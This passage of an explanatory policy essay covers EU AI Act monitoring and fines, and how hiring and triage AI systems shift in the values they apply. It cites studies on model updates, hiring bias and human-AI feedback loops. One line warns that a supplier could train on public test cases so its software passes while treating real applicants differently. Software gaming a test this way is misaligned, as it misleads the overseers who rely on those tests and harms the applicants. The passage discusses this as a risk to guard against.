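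This adds a step, but the amended article is wider in other ways. It covers "information" as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format and no longer mentions only Annex III systems. According to the preamble, these bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. An equality body with the monthly counts in a spreadsheet could calculate the subgroup's sensitivity itself instead of relying on the provider's summary.

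The right covers only documentation created or kept under the Act that the body needs for its work. If the provider never recorded patients' language, the authority has no subgroup figures to pass on. If the documentation is not enough to establish an infringement, Article 77 lets the equality body ask the authority to organise technical testing. Testers could enter pairs of invented patients who differ only in pulse and see how the scores change. But to show that the lower scores are wrong, they would need to know what happened to real patients.

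Equality bodies may also learn of a decline without asking, because the authority must inform them when a provider reports a serious incident that involves fundamental rights. Providers of systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, report to the AI Office instead. The Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The amended article does not expressly require the Office to inform the authority in the country where the patients were harmed.

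### Fines for failing to monitor

Article 99(4) of the Act lists breaches for which national authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a triage company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The list in the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces does not include Article 72.

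The Act's list of duties enforced by fines includes the duties of providers under Article 16. One of these is to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17, and post-market monitoring is part of that system. A provider with no monitoring therefore breaches a duty on the list. The same should apply to a provider that wrote a monitoring plan but never followed it, because Article 17 requires implementation as well as documentation. Failure to take corrective action is also covered, since Article 16 refers to Article 20. Article 99(1) also requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, and these may include fines for breaches that are not on the list.

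The AI Office does not need this indirect route, because the new Article 75c lets it impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If two companies sold similar triage software and neglected monitoring in the same way, the AI Office could therefore fine one directly for breaching Article 72, while a national authority would have to base its case against the other on Article 17 or national law.

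The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding, such as a promise to calculate sensitivity for named groups every quarter, and fine the company if it breaks them. Its power to impose fines expires after five years, but for a continuing infringement the five years start only when the infringement ends. A provider that had failed to monitor for eight years could therefore still be fined.

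The size of a fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. A slow decline in a small group lasts a long time but affects few people. Authorities also consider whether the company was negligent and whether it reported the infringement itself, so a provider that discovers a decline has a reason to report it. A provider that never calculated subgroup figures has nothing to report, and the authority would first have to show that the provider should have calculated them.

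## Slow shifts in the values a system applies

A provider can check a triage system against whether patients deteriorated, but many hiring decisions have no such fact to check against. Whether a five-year break to care for a child should count against a job applicant depends partly on what employers, society and the law consider fair. In practice, the weight that CV-ranking software gives the break determines how much it counts. That weight can change over the years, or stay the same while opinion about it changes.

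A value shift is a gradual change in the considerations that a system's decisions favour, or a growing gap between those considerations and what law or society now expects. The term describes a pattern in the decisions and does not imply that software holds values as people do. A shift can start in the system, in the world around it or among its users, and accuracy can stay high in each case.

If a provider builds CV-screening software on another company's language model, the software may start giving career breaks more weight when that company releases a new version. Most applicants are clearly suitable or clearly unsuitable, so their results stay the same. The update affects borderline applicants, and accuracy does not fall when the software selects one of them instead of another who is equally good.

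A new law that forbids employers to hold parental leave against applicants changes the standard that hiring software should meet. If the provider tests its software on CVs that recruiters labelled before the law existed, the software will match those labels as well as ever, because both follow the old standard.

Recruiters who see low scores for career breaks every day may gradually come to think less of such applicants themselves. The provider also uses these recruiters' decisions as the labels for checking the software. To an analyst, the change would look like concept shift, because similar CVs would now get different labels. But retraining would only make the system shift along with the labels it is checked against, as with the managers' ratings of part-time staff.

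### Steady agreement, fewer interviews

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a large employer each quarter, and 200 of them have had a career break. Their qualifications do not change over the year. The software recommends whom to interview, recruiters decide, and the provider retrains the software on their decisions every quarter. For the 200 applicants with a career break, the results are:

| Quarter | Selected by software | Selected by recruiters | Selected by both | Selected by neither | Agreement |
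|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 130 | 90% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 140 | 90% |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 150 | 90% |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 160 | 90% |

Agreement, the share of applicants whom both select or both reject, is 180 of 200 in every quarter. By the end of the year, half as many people with career breaks get an interview. The provider would not notice this from the agreement rate, even if it calculated the rate separately for this group.

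With the recruiters' decisions as labels, the software's sensitivity falls from 83% to 67%, which might prompt questions. But the fall depends on where the software and the recruiters disagree. If the disagreements had halved along with the selections, sensitivity would have stayed at 83% and agreement would have risen to 95%. The selection rate falls from 30% to 15% in both cases, so it is the better warning, although on its own it cannot rule out that the applicants were weaker.

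### When an update changes the system

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer opinion questions, although its name had not changed. Later research has looked at how training produces such changes.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small language models through post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on a large body of text into a usable assistant. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training one model to imitate answers from real chatbot conversations raised the neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training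 the same model on machine-written examples raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15.

Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall, so a provider that relied on those tests would have missed the change. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the next stage, training on people's preferences between answers, usually changes these stances little. Their results include sizeable exceptions, such as a 27-point rise in supportive answers on climate change.

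Even a modest imbalance in the training data can matter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models on sets in which one group supplied anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers, and measured:

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

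If group 1 supplies 70% of the training answers and the trained model agrees with that group 85% of the time, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. In the experiments, every training method amplified the imbalance on the topics in the training data, though much less when the models reasoned before answering. A provider that retrains on recruiters' decisions could therefore turn a slight preference against career breaks into a strong one.

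Balanced data reversed a preference when used in another round of imitation training, but a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers left models close to where they had started. Neutral models were easier to influence later. In one test, an intervention at the time of use changed 58% of the answers of models that had been neutral throughout, compared with 2% for models that had leaned Republican throughout.

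These experiments concern political opinions, which may not predict how a model treats CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested hiring directly, giving 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job adverts. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, accepted those with Black-sounding names 0.61 points more often, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant difference.

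If an employer's software had moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini, the direction of the bias would have reversed without any change in the employer's hiring policy. The applicants in each pair were equally qualified, so the models could have been equally good at picking qualified people. The study included only one model from 2023, and the models differ in more than age, so the results cannot show that the change was gradual or what caused it.

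Changing the model can also help applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models preferred CVs they had written themselves to equally good ones by people or other models, with a bias of 67% to 82% across major models. After a switch, applicants who used the new model to write their CVs might gain an advantage. *BiasLab* (2026) found that models lean consistently to one side when asked about employment gaps. It adds that such a preference is not necessarily harmful, but an employer should know if an update reverses it.

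### When law or social norms change

In *Design for value change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that designers should expect values to change during a technology's lifetime. New values can emerge, old ones can become more or less important, and people can come to understand a value differently. An employer might once have thought it fair to treat gaps the same way on every CV, and later decide that fairness means not penalising people for time spent caring for a child. Software built on the older idea would still apply it accurately. Van de Poel proposes designing systems that people can adapt later.

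The law can also change quickly. In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act came into force, the European Parliament and Council added a ban on systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They cited technological and societal developments since the Act's adoption. An image generator without adequate safeguards could become illegal under such a rule even if nobody had altered it.

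Unlike a new law, a change in social norms has no date or text, so a provider must find out what the current norms are before it can measure how far its software differs from them.

### When staff adopt the system's judgements

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder. An AI system trained on answers from people who had chosen "sad" 53% of the time chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged each set before seeing the system's answer. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% before working with the system to 61.4% by the last block of trials. Seeing other people's answers had no such effect.

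Recruiters who judge each CV before they see its score may therefore still not provide independent labels.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that, in simulated medical diagnosis, an AI system's influence can continue after people stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified tissue samples with help from a system that always got one type of sample wrong. Students who received no warning misclassified 29% of these samples while using the system and 19% after the researchers switched it off. Students told that 20% of the advice was wrong misclassified 13% and then 7%. The groups' error rates after the switch-off did not differ significantly, but a general warning did reduce the carried-over bias in a later experiment.

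Accuracy can hide this kind of adaptation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether sets of words contained a theme. Those who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as those who worked alone, but they needed less evidence to say yes. The study measures this with a threshold:

evidence threshold = −0.5 × [z(share of true cases accepted) + z(share of false cases accepted)]

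Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. A recruiter who accepts 70% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones is right 80% of the time and has a threshold of 0.38. If the recruiter later accepts 85% and 25%, accuracy is still 80%, but the threshold has fallen to −0.18. Participants who knew more about the task were no less affected, but they were lay people solving word puzzles, not professionals.

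Staff can also learn useful things from a system. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the share of patients with a kidney condition whom one clinician at the children's hospital sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. She had begun to predict an AI model's outputs while it was still in a silent trial. The hospital considers the change beneficial, though one clinician's record cannot rule out other causes. The case also suggests that a silent trial may not provide an unaffected baseline if the staff who help run it learn from the data.

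### Checks a monitoring plan could add

A provider can distinguish between these causes by having the same cases judged again. Suppose it stores 200 CVs from applicants with career breaks and gets these results:

| Who judges the 200 CVs | Selected in year 1 | Selected in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 30 |
| Employer's recruiters | 60 | 30 |
| Independent panel | 60 | 60 |

The CVs are the same, so weaker applicants cannot explain the fall. The software and the recruiters now both select fewer people, while the outside panel still selects as many as before. If the panel had instead selected 90 in year 3 and the software and recruiters had stayed at 60, a change in social norms would be the more likely explanation.

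To test a new version of the software, the provider can also use invented pairs of CVs that differ only in the career break. Invented applicants have no personal data to protect, which avoids most of the legal difficulties of subgroup monitoring. Only pairs with different results provide evidence of a preference. If b is the number of pairs in which only the applicant without a break passes, and c is the number in which only the applicant with a break passes, Gao and colleagues use this test:

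(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A test result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a career break had the same effect as a Black-sounding name had in GPT-3.5-turbo, 500 pairs would give counts of about 20 and 9 and a result of 3.4, which is below that threshold. With 2,000 pairs, the counts would be about 79 and 37, and the result would be about 14. There is little reason to use only a few hundred pairs, since software can easily process thousands. As with any slow decline, the provider should compare each version with the first as well as with the previous one.

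Fixed test cases become less realistic as jobs and CVs change, and they cover only the trade-offs somebody thought to include. If the cases become public, a supplier may train on them, and the software could then pass the test while treating real applicants differently.

Fresh labels from an independent panel can show that the software's standard is out of date, which rerunning the software cannot. The panel should include people the decisions affect, such as parents who have returned to work, and its members should not have used the software. Members may disagree, and a majority vote would conceal this, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own use of majority answers. Changing the members every year could also change the results, so the provider should keep some of them from one year to the next. Members may also have picked up similar preferences from other AI tools.

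Overrides and complaints are easier to track but harder to interpret. In the hiring example, recruiters override the software's recommendation for 10% of applicants with career breaks in every quarter, so the override rate would not reveal the change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models three ways people may respond to repeated use. They may rely on a system too much, start to ignore its alerts, or learn when to trust it. Fewer overrides could therefore mean that staff have become less critical or better at using the software. Complaints will be rare, as in triage, because few applicants know how the software treated them.

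The provider and the employer could also agree to review the target itself every year. They would ask whether "likely to be selected by our recruiters" is still what the software should predict, and whether new laws, court rulings or collective agreements affect the answer. An employer that has to keep a fundamental rights impact assessment up to date could update it during the same review. The people who chose the target might simply approve it again, but bringing in outsiders and recording the reasons for keeping the target would make that harder.

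### How far the AI Act helps

Some changes in the law can affect the result of Article 72's test of continuous compliance, because the bias checks under Article 10 cover discrimination that EU law prohibits. If a court decided that penalising career breaks was indirect sex discrimination because more women take them, a provider would have good reason to check its software for this bias, even if the software had passed earlier checks. But the software could still comply if it became stricter about career breaks within the law, or if social norms changed and the law did not.

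The amended Article 25(4) is more useful when a supplier updates its model. It requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the supplies the article covers. The article does not mention notice of updates, but a CV-screening provider can hardly evaluate continuous compliance without knowing when the underlying model has changed. The agreement should therefore identify the exact version, require notice before a change, and keep the old version available long enough for the provider to run its test cases on both.

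Besides notice of an update, the provider needs access to test the model itself, because the supplier may not know how the update affects the model's treatment of career breaks. Checking the new training data may not reveal the effect either. Liu and colleagues found that preferences passed from one model to another through training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. A small software company may struggle to get these terms from a large AI developer. One alternative is to run its own copy of an openly available model, which changes only when the provider changes it. A new version may still count as a substantial modification, depending on what the provider planned for at the first assessment.

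Human oversight protects against value shifts less than it might seem to. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose applicants for interview with and without simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they selected white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the advice strongly favoured one group for high-status jobs, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. In some conditions, the advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

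Some evidence also supports oversight. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those produced by AI alone. More deliberation led to fairer results. An employer could therefore give recruiters time to search for candidates themselves before they see any recommendations. But this works only while the recruiters' judgement stays independent, and Article 14's warning about over-reliance does not require anyone to check whether the recruiters' own standards have changed.

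### Who should decide what counts as fair

Some people would object that these judgements belong to legislators and courts. Unlike a software company or a panel it has picked, a parliament has a democratic mandate to decide how employers may treat career breaks, and a court hears both sides before it interprets the law. If the company adjusted its model whenever opinion seemed to change, applicants would face unpredictable standards and perhaps the company's own political views.

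The objection is right about who should set the standard, but much of this monitoring only checks whether the software still applies the standard its users chose. A provider can notice that the system now selects 30 of the same 200 CVs for interview instead of 60 without needing a new theory of fairness. If the provider ignores the change, an update or a habit among recruiters will have altered the hiring standard without any legislator or court deciding to alter it. Courts can intervene only if somebody brings a case, and a rejected applicant sees only one result, not the trend.

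The objection is stronger when the software has stayed the same and only social norms have changed. In that case, if a panel takes a new view, the provider and the employer should reconsider the model's target rather than automatically adopt that view. They should record their reasons for keeping or changing the target and make the evidence available to the authorities and courts that may have to judge it.
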